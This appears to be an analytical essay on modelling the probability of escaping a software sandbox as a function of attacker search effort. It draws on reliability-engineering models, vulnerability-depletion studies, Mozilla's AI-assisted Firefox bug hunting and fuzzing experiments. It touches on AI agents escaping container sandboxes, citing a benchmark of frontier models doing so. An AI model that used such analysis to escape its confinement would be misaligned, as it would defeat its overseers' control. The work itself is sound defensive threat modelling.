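# Modeling sandbox escape probability as a function of attacker search capability

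## What does it mean to model a sandbox escape as a search for bugs?

A sandbox is software or hardware that runs a program while limiting what the program can read, change or contact. Browsers use sandboxes to run code from web pages, cloud companies use them to separate customers' programs, and AI developers use them to run AI agents, which write and execute code on their own. An escape happens when the program gains access that the sandbox is meant to block.

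A sandbox consists largely of code, so its security depends on how free that code is of exploitable bugs. We can quantify this risk by treating the bugs as a finite but unknown set, treating the attacker as someone who draws from that set by putting in effort, and calculating how the probability of escape rises as the attacker puts in more effort or searches better. The mathematics comes from reliability engineering, where people have modeled the failures of buggy software since at least the early 1970s.

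### Sandboxes and the bugs that break them

Containers, virtual machines and browser processes are common kinds of sandbox. A container uses features of the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, to hide the rest of the machine from a program. The program and the host still share that kernel, so one bug in it can break the separation. A virtual machine gives the program a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps the simulated computer separate from the real one. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum and considers ordinary containers generally too weak to serve as a strong boundary on their own.

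Browsers run some of their parts in sandboxes. In Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, a privileged process called the broker supervises one or more restricted processes. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar split in Firefox, which runs untrusted web content in a process with few rights so that an attacker who takes over that process does not get access to the whole system.

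Suppose an attacker publishes a recipe page with an attack hidden in one of its pictures. When someone opens the page, the browser decodes the picture in a restricted process. A mistake in the decoder may let the attacker run code there, but that code still cannot read the visitor's files, because it has to go through the broker. To get out, the attacker needs another mistake, in the broker or in the operating system. Each of these mistakes is a vulnerability, a bug that lets someone break a security rule of the system. An exploit chain is a series of vulnerabilities used in sequence because no single one is enough. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the browser's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it.

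The attack surface is all the code and hardware that the confined program can influence. The trusted base is the code and hardware that must be correct for the sandbox to hold. The two overlap. The broker belongs to both, but the picture decoder belongs only to the attack surface, because the sandbox is there to contain its failure. Trusted bases can be large. KVM and QEMU, a popular pair of programs for running virtual machines, together have more than a million lines of code, according to *Firecracker* (2020), a paper on a slimmer replacement.

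### From leaks to effort

The problem predates browsers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs a service program written by someone else and wants to stop it from passing the customer's data to its owner. Lampson listed six ways the data might leak. The service could simply write it to a file in the owner's directory, but it could also encode it in the bill it produces, or vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time can read a message from the changes in speed. Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop all this, but Lampson thought the rule quite impractical, since even routine calls to the operating system can leak. The customer therefore has to trust some supervising program that stays unconfined.

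Lampson was concerned with data leaks, which are a narrower problem than escape as the term is used here. (Marchand and colleagues, for instance, count an AI agent as having escaped when it retrieves a file on the host, outside its container.) But the structure of Lampson's argument also applies to escape. He described the number of possible leakage channels in a supervisor as "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and held that its designers must list and block every one. He also conceded that no rigorous way of identifying them all was likely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity. For escape, the counterpart to Lampson's set of channels is the bug pool, which is the finite, unknown set of exploitable bugs in one fixed version of a sandbox.

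*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) added probability, which Lampson's note lacks, by analogy with reliability engineering. A reliability engineer describes a program by its chance of running for a given time without failing. Time is a poor measure for attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, and an attacker can learn about a system off-line or practice on a different one. The paper therefore replaces time with the effort that the attacker expends. Its security function, R(e) = P(E > e), is the probability that E, the effort needed for the next breach, exceeds e. The escape curve, which plots the probability of escape against effort for a given attacker and sandbox, is 1 − R(e).

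Their "effort" included money, elapsed time and the attacker's experience and ability. To study what a smarter attacker changes, it is better to separate effort from capability. Search effort is the amount of hours, attempts, tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) or money the attacker uses. Search capability is how much the attacker finds per unit of effort, and which bugs it can find at all. The choice of unit is partly a matter of convenience. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) converts between hours and attempts by assuming a constant rate of attempts, and Marchand and colleagues plot their agents' success against both tokens and dollars.

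### One bug, then several

Start with a single bug and an attacker who tries inputs at random. If the bug shows itself on a small fraction p of all inputs, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to exp(−pn). Measured in general units of effort, with bug i found at a rate r_i per unit, the chance that the attacker has found it by effort E is

1 − exp(−r_i E)

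and the average effort needed is 1/r_i. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, built a whole family of reliability models on this formula, giving each flaw in a program its own rate. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, applied the same expression to security bugs. For a sandbox, r_i has to cover the whole job of finding the bug and making it work, since a bug that the attacker notices but cannot use gets nobody out.

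Now let there be several bugs, any one of which is enough for escape. If the finds are independent, the chance of missing all of them is the product of the separate chances of missing each, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The chance of having found at least one is therefore

1 − exp(−E × sum of the r_i)

Only the total rate at which bugs turn up matters, so many rare bugs can add up to a serious problem. In Anderson's extreme case, a system contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. Their combined rate is one per thousand hours, so the first bug appears after about a thousand hours.

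The table gives the chance of escape for a hypothetical sandbox with three bugs, and for repaired versions of it. The attacker finds the easy bug at a rate of 1 per 10 hours, the medium one at 1 per 1,000 hours and the hard one at 1 per 100,000 hours.

| Bugs present | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours | No limit on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, medium and hard | 63.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
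| Medium and hard | 1.0% | 63.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Hard only | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When all three bugs are present, the easy one accounts for nearly all of the risk. On its own, it would give the attacker a 63.2% chance of escape at ten hours. Fixing it is well worthwhile because the attacker then needs about a hundred times as much effort for the same chance of escape. Fixing the medium bug as well raises the required effort by another factor of a hundred. The last column doesn't change until the third bug is fixed too.

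### When effort has no limit

The last column follows from the formula. For any total rate r above zero, exp(−rE) shrinks toward zero as E grows, so the probability of escape approaches 1 if at least one usable bug exists and stays at zero otherwise. When an escape needs two particular bugs together, the chance of having both is the product of the two separate chances. That product also approaches 1 if both bugs exist, but stays at zero if either is missing, however much the attacker searches for the other.

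Nobody outside knows which row of the table describes a real sandbox, so the existence of a bug has to enter as a probability too:

P(escape by effort E) = P(a usable bug or complete chain exists) × P(the attacker has found it by E, given that it exists)

As effort grows without limit, the second factor goes to 1, so the escape probability approaches the first factor. This value, called the limiting escape probability, depends on how likely it is that a bug exists, and not on the rates r_i, which measure difficulty.

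Littlewood and colleagues left open whether R(e) falls to zero as effort becomes infinite, so that a breach is certain, or levels off above zero, so that even infinite effort might fail. They thought it plausible that an attacker would believe the latter. Reliability research has since made the corresponding idea precise for ordinary failures. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance that a program survives n uses as the probability that it has no faults, plus the probability that it has some multiplied by a term that decays exponentially with n. The first part is a floor that does not depend on n. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how useful such a floor can be. To be 90% sure that a system will get through 10,000 independent demands, an assessor can either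 demonstrate a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per demand, or show with 90% probability that the software has no relevant faults. The latter claim holds for any number of demands and any pattern of use. They add that similar definitions could apply to security-critical software, where "fault-free" would have to cover every input an attacker might construct.

So the difficulty of finding a bug determines how soon an escape is likely, while the probability that a bug exists limits the risk from any attacker. A sandbox can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a large, heavily tested sandbox can contain only the hard bug, with probability 80%, and a small new one can contain only the easy bug, with probability 5%. After ten hours of attack, the escape probability is 0.008% for the large sandbox and 3.2% for the small one. The two probabilities are equal at about 6,500 hours.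 By 100,000 hours, the large sandbox has reached 51% and is still rising toward 80%, while the small one has long since levelled off at 5%. A test with a modest budget would therefore favor the large sandbox, even though the small one is safer against a very strong attacker.

Any fixed version of a sandbox either has a usable bug or does not, so a limiting probability of 80% can describe either an owner's uncertainty about whether one exists or the share of similar sandboxes that have one. Littlewood and colleagues favored the first reading. Rushby and colleagues suggest the second when they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed the same checks might ever fail. On that reading, a sufficiently persistent attacker would eventually escape 80 of 100 similar sandboxes, and no attacker could escape the other 20.

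### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the software version stays fixed, with no bugs repaired or added during the search, that bugs are found independently of one another, and that each bug's rate is constant. Miller did not expect either of the last two assumptions to hold exactly, even for ordinary failures. In experiments at a NASA laboratory, a program with two bugs could fail more often than the bugs' separate failure rates would predict. The exponential formula also fails to hold when inputs change non-randomly over time or the program's input has a "memory", and both conditions describe a deliberate attacker fairly well. Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which makes success rarer as effort accumulates, and to learn from failed attempts, which makes it more frequent. They acknowledged that these two effects might roughly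 cancel.

There is a little evidence that real attacks sometimes fit the simple model. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) collected data from intrusion experiments and divided the attackers' work into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative phase. Times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as the simple model requires. Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to be much rarer in the other two phases, and the innovative phase, when attackers have run out of known methods, looks most like a search for zero-days. The exact shape of the escape curve is therefore only modestly reliable. The curve's limit as search grows is more reliable, because it requires only that the chance of finding the bug not fall too fast as the search continues, even if attempts are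 not independent and rates are not constant.

The model assumes that the attacker can find every bug in the pool, which may not be true. If the attacker doesn't understand some class of bug, the rate of finding bugs in that class is zero, however long the search lasts. The curve then levels off at the probability that a bug this attacker can find exists, and that probability may be higher for a more capable attacker in the same sandbox. The only limit on the risk that applies to every attacker is the probability that no usable bug or chain of bugs exists. The model also assumes unlimited attempts, but a real search may end early because a defender notices it or a failed attempt crashes the machine.

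The model counts only effort spent looking for bugs, so it excludes persuading a human operator to open the sandbox. The escape curve therefore covers only technical routes, and a sandbox with no exploitable bugs can still fail if someone with the authority to let the program out decides to do so. Littlewood and colleagues defined effort more broadly. They used a bribe as an example of an attack that can be modeled in terms of effort but not time, because its chance of success depends on its size and the attacker spends it all at once. Marchand and colleagues also leave human persuasion out of their tests.

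## Is the set of bugs in a sandbox finite?

The assumption that a sandbox contains a finite number of bugs allows for a sandbox with none. If there were always one more usable bug to find, the limiting escape probability would be 100% for every sandbox, and better engineering could only delay the attacker.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers have long argued over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. The security analyst Dan Geer reasoned that if they are sparse, fixing each one makes a system meaningfully safer, but if they are dense, fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security" (recounted in Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026, *Vulnerability Abundance*). Geer believed they were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. The security writer Bruce Schneier called them plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones still helps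 a great deal. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, quotes both and thinks they disagree less than their wording suggests.

Under the formula for several bugs, fixing one bug lowers the total rate by that bug's share of it. That share is about 99% for the easy bug in the three-bug sandbox. In Anderson's example, each bug's share is only a millionth, so fixing a thousand of them lowers the total by just 0.1%. Anderson's bugs are dense in Geer's sense, even though there are finitely many.

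Every fix can also matter when the supply of bugs is endless. For example, a program could have infinitely many bugs, where the attacker finds the first at a rate of 1 per 10 hours, the next at 1 per 20 hours, the next at 1 per 40 hours, and so on. These rates add up to 1 per 5 hours, and fixing the bugs in that order halves the total each time. But a sufficiently patient attacker still gets out, however many bugs the owner fixes. Whether the set is finite therefore matters most for the limiting escape probability, while Geer's question is about how quickly fixes reduce the risk of escape.

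### Do new finds become rarer?

If people are using up a finite set of bugs, new finds should become rarer over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. He assumed that each release of a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities, and pointed out that if the discovery rate never falls, the projected number is effectively infinite.

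Rescorla first followed four operating systems from release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. Neither linear nor exponential fits showed a significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of them, and the Windows data were too irregular for an exponential fit. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. A curve fitted to all 1,391 usable records did decline, and it implied that half the vulnerabilities are found in about two and a half years. Rescorla considered this a best case for depletion, because recently released programs could not yet have old bugs, which made old bugs look rarer than they were.

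He concluded only that he could not rule out a constant discovery rate. The rate may still have declined slowly, which would be easy to miss with a few dozen vulnerabilities per release.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter gathered more careful data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They followed it for 7.5 years and 15 releases, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. They merged reports from five sources and checked old source code to find when each bug had entered. Of the 140 vulnerabilities they collected, 87 were "foundational", meaning that version 2.3 already contained them. Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

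It was slow, though. The median lifetime of a foundational vulnerability was at least 2.6 years, and the true figure may be higher because the data omit vulnerabilities that nobody had yet found. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven mathematical models of how discoveries become rarer over time. Only a logarithmic model fitted acceptably, and from it they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities. That percentage is weak evidence for a finite set, because in a logarithmic model the expected total number of discoveries grows without limit, even as discoveries become rarer.

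Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and 9 years of Firefox, both ending in 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, and concluded that both programs had become more secure with age. They estimated that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities per million lines of code was generally falling in both, although Firefox had about ten times as many. They warned that the figures for recent releases might still rise, since a vulnerability can take years to find.

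The rate of finds can also fall because people search less hard. Rescorla could not correct for this, because his only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter had the same difficulty, since vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find more bugs, or that Mozilla assigns more people when there is more to fix.

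### Arguments that the supply never ends

Spring thinks measurements of this kind cannot settle the question, and argues from the theory of computation instead. The theory describes a computer as a Turing machine, an idealized device with unlimited memory that moves from one state to the next. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop.

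Spring imagines a function that labels every state of a machine as secure or vulnerable. Labeling them all requires determining whether the list of states ever ends, which it does only if the machine halts. Computing the labels for every machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Spring concludes that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

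This goes well beyond what the proof supports. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that works on every program, but a particular program may still have many vulnerabilities, a few or none. Spring accepts that someone could define the labels for a specific machine after watching it run to its end. His argument also counts states, and one coding mistake can produce an enormous number of vulnerable states that one repair removes.

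Real computers also have limited memory. Spring concedes that vulnerabilities in an isolated system with 4 GB of memory are "not technically infinite", but argues that the difference has no practical importance. If a program may use 3.5 GB, its memory can be in roughly 10^8,400,000,000 states. Even if a verification tool could summarize every kilobyte in a single statement, about 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain, and cryptographers consider 10^77 possibilities too many to search. Connecting the computer to a network makes the possible inputs endless.

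These numbers are a good reason not to try to secure a sandbox by checking every state, but they are much weaker evidence of how many bugs there are to fix. A frozen version of a sandbox is a finite text running on finite hardware, so it has only finitely many places that could need a repair, and finitely many combinations of those places. If each bug corresponds to the repair that removes it, the number of bugs is finite no matter how much input an attacker can send.

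Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos tried to settle the question by building an example. Their Vulnerability Factory is a 622-line program that starts with 11 deliberate flaws, each of a different well-known type. Every time it runs, it writes and loads a new module with five more flaws, whose details depend on a counter that goes up by one. After k runs, the total is 11 + 5k, which eventually exceeds any proposed limit. A programmer can repair each module without touching the others, so Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that each flaw would qualify for its own number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

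Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that the Factory as written contains only 11 flaws, and answer that vulnerabilities also lie in the paths a program takes as it runs. That is a fair way to count what the Factory can eventually produce, but a bug pool belongs to one fixed version. After a thousand runs the Factory has 5,011 flaws because it has become a thousand modules larger, and anyone who froze it then could list them all. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that people may still be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular, well-engineered piece of software.

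Some real sandboxes resemble the Factory because they generate code as they run. Browsers, for example, contain a just-in-time compiler, which translates programs from web pages into machine code while the programs are running. If the compiler has a bug, it can keep producing faulty code indefinitely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, describes how one incorrect equality check could make Firefox's compiler skip a necessary step. The compiler could produce an unlimited amount of faulty code this way, but only that check needed correcting.

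The number of bugs still depends on how you count them. In the same post, Mozilla describes several escapes, reported by outside researchers, that all relied on the same weakness. Mozilla changed the design so that the approach stopped working, rather than fixing each escape separately. You could reasonably count those escapes as several bugs or as one, but the count is finite either way.

### What stronger searchers found in Firefox

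In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), the Firefox team took the opposite view to Spring's. It wrote that the "defects are finite" and expected defenders to become able to find them all.

The team had just finished two rounds of searching with AI models made by Anthropic. The first, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The second, with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In total it fixed 423 security bugs in April. Of the other 152, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 internally, using Mythos Preview, other models and older techniques such as fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. April's total was nearly 20 times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5 reported in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla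 Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

Mozilla notes that an attacker would usually need to chain several such bugs to compromise Firefox. It also doesn't normally check whether a bug is exploitable. It rates a bug as high severity based on typical crash symptoms and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. The number of exploitable bugs is therefore probably smaller than the raw counts. We can't tell how much smaller from records of real attacks, because attackers have little reason to use every bug that would work. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite estimates that attackers have exploited only about 3% to 6% of published vulnerabilities.

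The jump from 22 to 271 also can't be credited entirely to the newer model. Mozilla says that over the same few months it greatly improved how it steered the models and filtered their output, and built its own system for running many searches in parallel. Part of the increase could therefore come from more search effort, not just more search capability.

Even so, the results cast doubt on estimates of the pool's size based on earlier searches. As of 2020, the data suggested that Firefox's vulnerabilities were gradually running out. Six years later, a better search found hundreds in a short time. One of the bugs that Mozilla made public was 15 years old and another was 20, so people had been searching the surrounding code for years without finding them. Another was in code that both Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively.

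This can happen whenever some bugs are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs. With existing methods, searchers find each of 100 easy bugs at a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours, and each of 900 hard bugs at a rate of 1 per 10 million hours. At first, a new bug turns up about every 10 hours. After 3,000 hours, the searchers have found about 95 bugs, and a new one turns up only about every 200 hours. More than 90% of the bugs are still there, even though the program appears nearly clean. If someone then invents a method that finds the hard bugs a thousand times as fast, a hard bug will turn up about every 11 hours.

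So a decline in new finds may only mean that the current searchers have found nearly all the bugs they can. The decline in OpenBSD is good evidence that this was happening there, but much weaker evidence about how many bugs a better searcher could still have found.

Mozilla gives reasons to think this won't go on forever. An elite human researcher could have found every bug that Mythos Preview found, and Mozilla had seen no type of bug that humans can find and the model can't. Firefox is also divided into modules so that people can reason about whether it works correctly, and Mozilla thinks this limits how strange its bugs can be. The argument about design is plausible, but the evidence from the model's finds is thin, because a searcher with roughly human abilities will mostly report bugs that humans could find, whether or not there are others.

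In a follow-up two weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not "bottomed on all the latent bugs" and that its scans still concentrated on selected parts of the code. In a program this large, a finite number of bugs offers little protection by itself. The versions of Firefox released before these searches very probably contained at least one complete exploit chain.

### A different pool with every update

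Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI bug-finding favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. But updates that remove old bugs often add new code, which may have new bugs.

In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities entered the code after version 2.3. By the end of the study, people had reported 33 vulnerabilities per million lines in the code added or changed in version 2.4, compared with 8.6 per million in the original code. However, much of the version 2.4 code had security functions, so people may just have examined it more closely. Shi and colleagues found that later OpenBSD and Firefox developers did not reliably write safer code than earlier ones, and that overall security improved because developers kept fixing old bugs.

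Mozilla warned that as AI writes more of the code, software may grow too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding its bugs may grow at least as fast as search tools improve. Mozilla's confidence that defenders can find every bug depends on people being able to understand the code.

The model has to treat each version of a sandbox as having its own pool of bugs, which is finite but of unknown size. An update removes some bugs and may add others. Equations for a pool that refills can describe this process over time, but the limiting escape probability applies to only one version. The owner has to estimate it again after an update, and a long record of failed attacks on the old version is only partial evidence about the new one.

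## How does the chance of finding an escape grow with search effort?

Drawing the escape curve of a real sandbox would require the discovery rate of every bug in its pool, which nobody knows. Reliability engineers have the same problem with ordinary failures. They assume a pattern in the rates, fit it to the failures seen so far, and use the fitted curve to predict how many bugs remain and how soon the next one will appear. Patterns that give similar rates for easy bugs can give very different rates for hard ones. Most of the easy bugs in a heavily tested sandbox are already gone, so the predicted chance of escape can depend heavily on which pattern is assumed.

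### Three models and their last bugs

The classical models describe a team that runs a program until it fails, fixes the bug responsible, and continues. An attacker doesn't fix bugs, but one who records each bug found and ignores repeats follows the same curve, because the curve depends only on when each bug first appears.

Until 1975, modelers measured time by the calendar, according to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002). Musa, after whom one of the models below is named, then proposed using execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, and predictions improved.

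The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, assumes a fixed number of bugs, N, all equally easy to find. If each bug is found at rate r and the team has already found i of them, new bugs turn up at a rate of (N − i) × r. With 100 bugs and a rate of 1 per 1,000 hours for each, the first takes 10 hours to find on average. The last takes an average of 1,000 hours after the 99th, and finding all 100 takes about 5,200 hours. The last bug takes longer because it is the only one left to find, even though it is as easy to find as the others were.

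The Goel-Okumoto model keeps the equal rates but lets the number of bugs vary randomly around a mean N, following a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events. The expected number found by effort E is

M(E) = N × (1 − exp(−rE))

which rises quickly and then flattens out at N. Miller showed that nobody can tell this model from Jelinski-Moranda by watching a single debugging run. For escape, though, they have different limits. If a sandbox has exactly three usable bugs, a patient attacker always gets out. If three is only the average, there is a 5% chance that it has none, and the escape curve stops at 95%.

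In the Musa-Okumoto model, bugs differ in difficulty and the number found grows logarithmically:

M(E) = A × ln(1 + E/b)

Here A and b are constants. Once E is well above b, each doubling of effort yields about 0.69 × A new bugs. The model assumes an endless supply of increasingly rare bugs. Miller allowed this assumption to be read either as a claim about the program or as a convenient approximation when the true number of bugs is large but finite.

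A small example shows how much depends on this choice. Lyu gives a sample record of 24 failures, which arrive at about four per eight hours at first and one per eight hours by the end of the third day. The table shows the results of fitting both models to that record by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the constants that make the observed failures most probable.

| Total search time | Bugs found, Goel-Okumoto | Bugs found, Musa-Okumoto |
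|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (end of the data) | 24 | 24 |
| 144 hours | 29 | 34 |
| 720 hours | 31 | 63 |
| 7,200 hours | 31 | 106 |

The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models fit the 24 failures almost equally well, but the first puts the number of remaining bugs at about seven and the second sets no limit on it.

### Why the discovery rate falls as 1 over time

Large programs usually follow the slower curve. Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the testing time. This was puzzling because the chance that any single bug survives testing falls exponentially, which is much faster. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how the exponential declines of many bugs can add up to a 1/t law. They credit Bishop and Bloomfield with publishing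 a similar result in 1996.

Anderson, who applied the law to security bugs, describes it informally. After ten minutes of testing, you might find a bug that takes ten minutes to find on average, and after half an hour, with luck, one that takes 42 minutes. After a million hours, you should have found nearly every bug that takes less than a million hours to find, so the next one will probably take about another million hours.

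A bug that searchers find at rate r per hour is still undiscovered after E hours of search with probability exp(−rE), so its expected contribution to the discovery rate is r × exp(−rE). Very easy bugs contribute almost nothing because someone has already found them, and very hard bugs because they so rarely turn up. The contribution is largest for bugs with r = 1/E, where it equals about 0.37/E. Most new finds after 1,000 hours are therefore bugs that take something like 1,000 hours to find, and that figure grows in proportion to the search effort.

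If the pool has about the same number of bugs in each tenfold band of difficulty, the number of bugs near the peak stays roughly constant as search effort E grows, while the peak's height falls as 1/E. The total discovery rate is therefore k/E, where k is about 0.43 times the number of bugs per band.

The discovery rate also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how the difficulties vary. Since each bug contributes at most 0.37/E, the discovery rate for a pool of N bugs is at most 0.37 × N/E. With 100 bugs, after 1,000 hours of search, an attacker can find new ones no faster than about one every 27 hours on average.

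The k/E ceiling is more reliable than the 1/t law. If all the bugs are equally hard to find, as in Jelinski-Moranda, the rate eventually falls exponentially and drops far below k/E. Brady and colleagues expect the same in a small system with only a few defects. In large systems, they expect the 1/t law to hold when the number of tests is far above the initial number of bugs but far below the number of possible inputs. The IBM data fit this fairly well. Among the easier bugs, the number per band rose with difficulty, then levelled off into the even spread that the law requires.

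Under this law, software engineers who want a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures on average should expect to test it for at least 10,000 hours. The law is moderately encouraging for an attacker who has found nothing yet, because each doubling of total effort gives the same chance of success. Suppose that usable bugs turn up randomly at rate k/E, where E is the effort spent so far. The chance of finding at least one while doubling the total effort is then 1 − 2^(−k). With k = 1, an attacker who has searched for 1,000 hours without success has a 50% chance in the next 1,000 hours, and one who has searched for a million has a 50% chance in the next million. With k = 0.1, the chance per doubling is about 7%.

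All this assumes that the search stays the same. Brady and colleagues point out that real testers concentrate on the parts of a program they know or care about. If a team runs t tests on a tenth of a uniform program, that tenth is as clean as if they had run 10t tests on the whole program, and the rest is untested. This is why a program can seem very reliable to one tester and then fail quickly when a colleague tries it. A sandbox that has seemed secure could likewise fail quickly when a new attacker looks in a different place.

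### A general formula with an unknown number of bugs

Miller found that the three models belong to one family, in which each bug's rate r is drawn at random from a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, where b is in units of effort. The bugs are nearly equal in difficulty when a is large, but a small a gives a few easy bugs and a great many hard ones.

To get the escape curve, start by averaging the survival chance exp(−rE) over the gamma distribution. This gives the chance that a bug of unknown difficulty survives:

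(b/(b + E))^a

So each bug has a chance of 1 − (b/(b + E))^a of being among the finds. If the number of usable bugs follows a Poisson distribution with mean N, and searchers find them independently, then the number found is also Poisson, with mean

N × [1 − (b/(b + E))^a]

A Poisson count with mean m is zero with probability exp(−m). If any one bug is enough for escape, the attacker fails only when the count is zero, so

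P(E) = 1 − exp(−N × [1 − (b/(b + E))^a])

As E grows without limit, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the escape probability approaches 1 − exp(−N). As before, this limit doesn't depend on how hard the bugs are to find, which a and b describe here.

As an example, we can compare a sandbox that has three usable bugs on average with one that has 0.05, using a = 0.3 and b = 1. These numbers don't come from any real sandbox.

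| Search effort | Share of bugs found | Escape probability, N = 3 | Escape probability, N = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 43% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 51% | 79% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 75% | 89% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 93% | 4.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 95% | 4.9% |

In both sandboxes, a search with 100 units of effort has a 75% chance of finding any given bug. In the first sandbox, the attacker finds 2.2 bugs on average, so they very likely have at least one. About 95% of sandboxes of the second kind have no bug at all, and even a perfect search would fail in those. Among sandboxes that do have a usable bug, the attacker escapes from 94% of the first kind and 75% of the second. Most of the gap between the overall escape probabilities, 89% and 3.7%, therefore comes from whether a bug exists rather than how hard it is to find.

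The formula also shows how long the hardest bugs can go unfound. With these values, searchers find half the pool in about 9 units of effort, 90% in about 2,150 and 99% in about 4.6 million. If all the bugs were equally hard to find and half took 9 units, 99% would take only about 60. When the shape is 1 or less, the average effort needed to find a bug is infinite, even though an endless search would find every bug.

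Both classical curves are limits of this formula. If a becomes very large while b grows in proportion to it, the bugs become equally easy to find and the expected number found follows Goel-Okumoto. If a shrinks toward zero while N grows so that N × a stays fixed, the expected number follows Musa-Okumoto, with A equal to N × a. Between these limits, the discovery rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/E^(1 + a), a little faster than the 1/t law. The formula also covers earlier testing by a defender, which uses up the steepest part of the curve before the attacker starts.

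### What happens when you add more machines

Fuzzing is a good test of these curves because effort is easy to count. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most of the programs, 263 with 58.3 million lines of code in total, came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for fuzzing open-source software. They ran LibFuzzer on each of these for six hours and repeated the experiment four times. They also ran it 20 times, for six hours each time, on each of 25 programs that contained at least one known vulnerability. They ran AFL on five other programs for 96 hours each and on a sixth for 90 days.

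The study simulated thousands of machines by taking the records from these runs and dividing all the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if a single fuzzer had worked faster. Real machines lose some time coordinating and sharing what they find, so scaling up takes more computing power than the study estimated.

Each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new vulnerabilities. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the number found. A linear increase in new vulnerabilities therefore takes exponentially more machines. By contrast, twice the machines can find the same vulnerabilities again in half the time. On those 25 programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to match what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

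Böhme and Falk explain the straight line as a sum of S-shaped curves, one for each bug. Each curve plots the chance of finding that bug against the number of doublings. The chance stays near zero for a long time, climbs from about 12% to 98% over five doublings, and then stays near 100%. If the bugs vary enough in difficulty, each new doubling moves a similar number of them up the steep part of their curves. In simulations with 1,000 bugs, the total was close to a straight line. With one bug, it was a single S-curve. Böhme and Falk note that the law doesn't hold in that case, or when all the bugs are equally hard to find.

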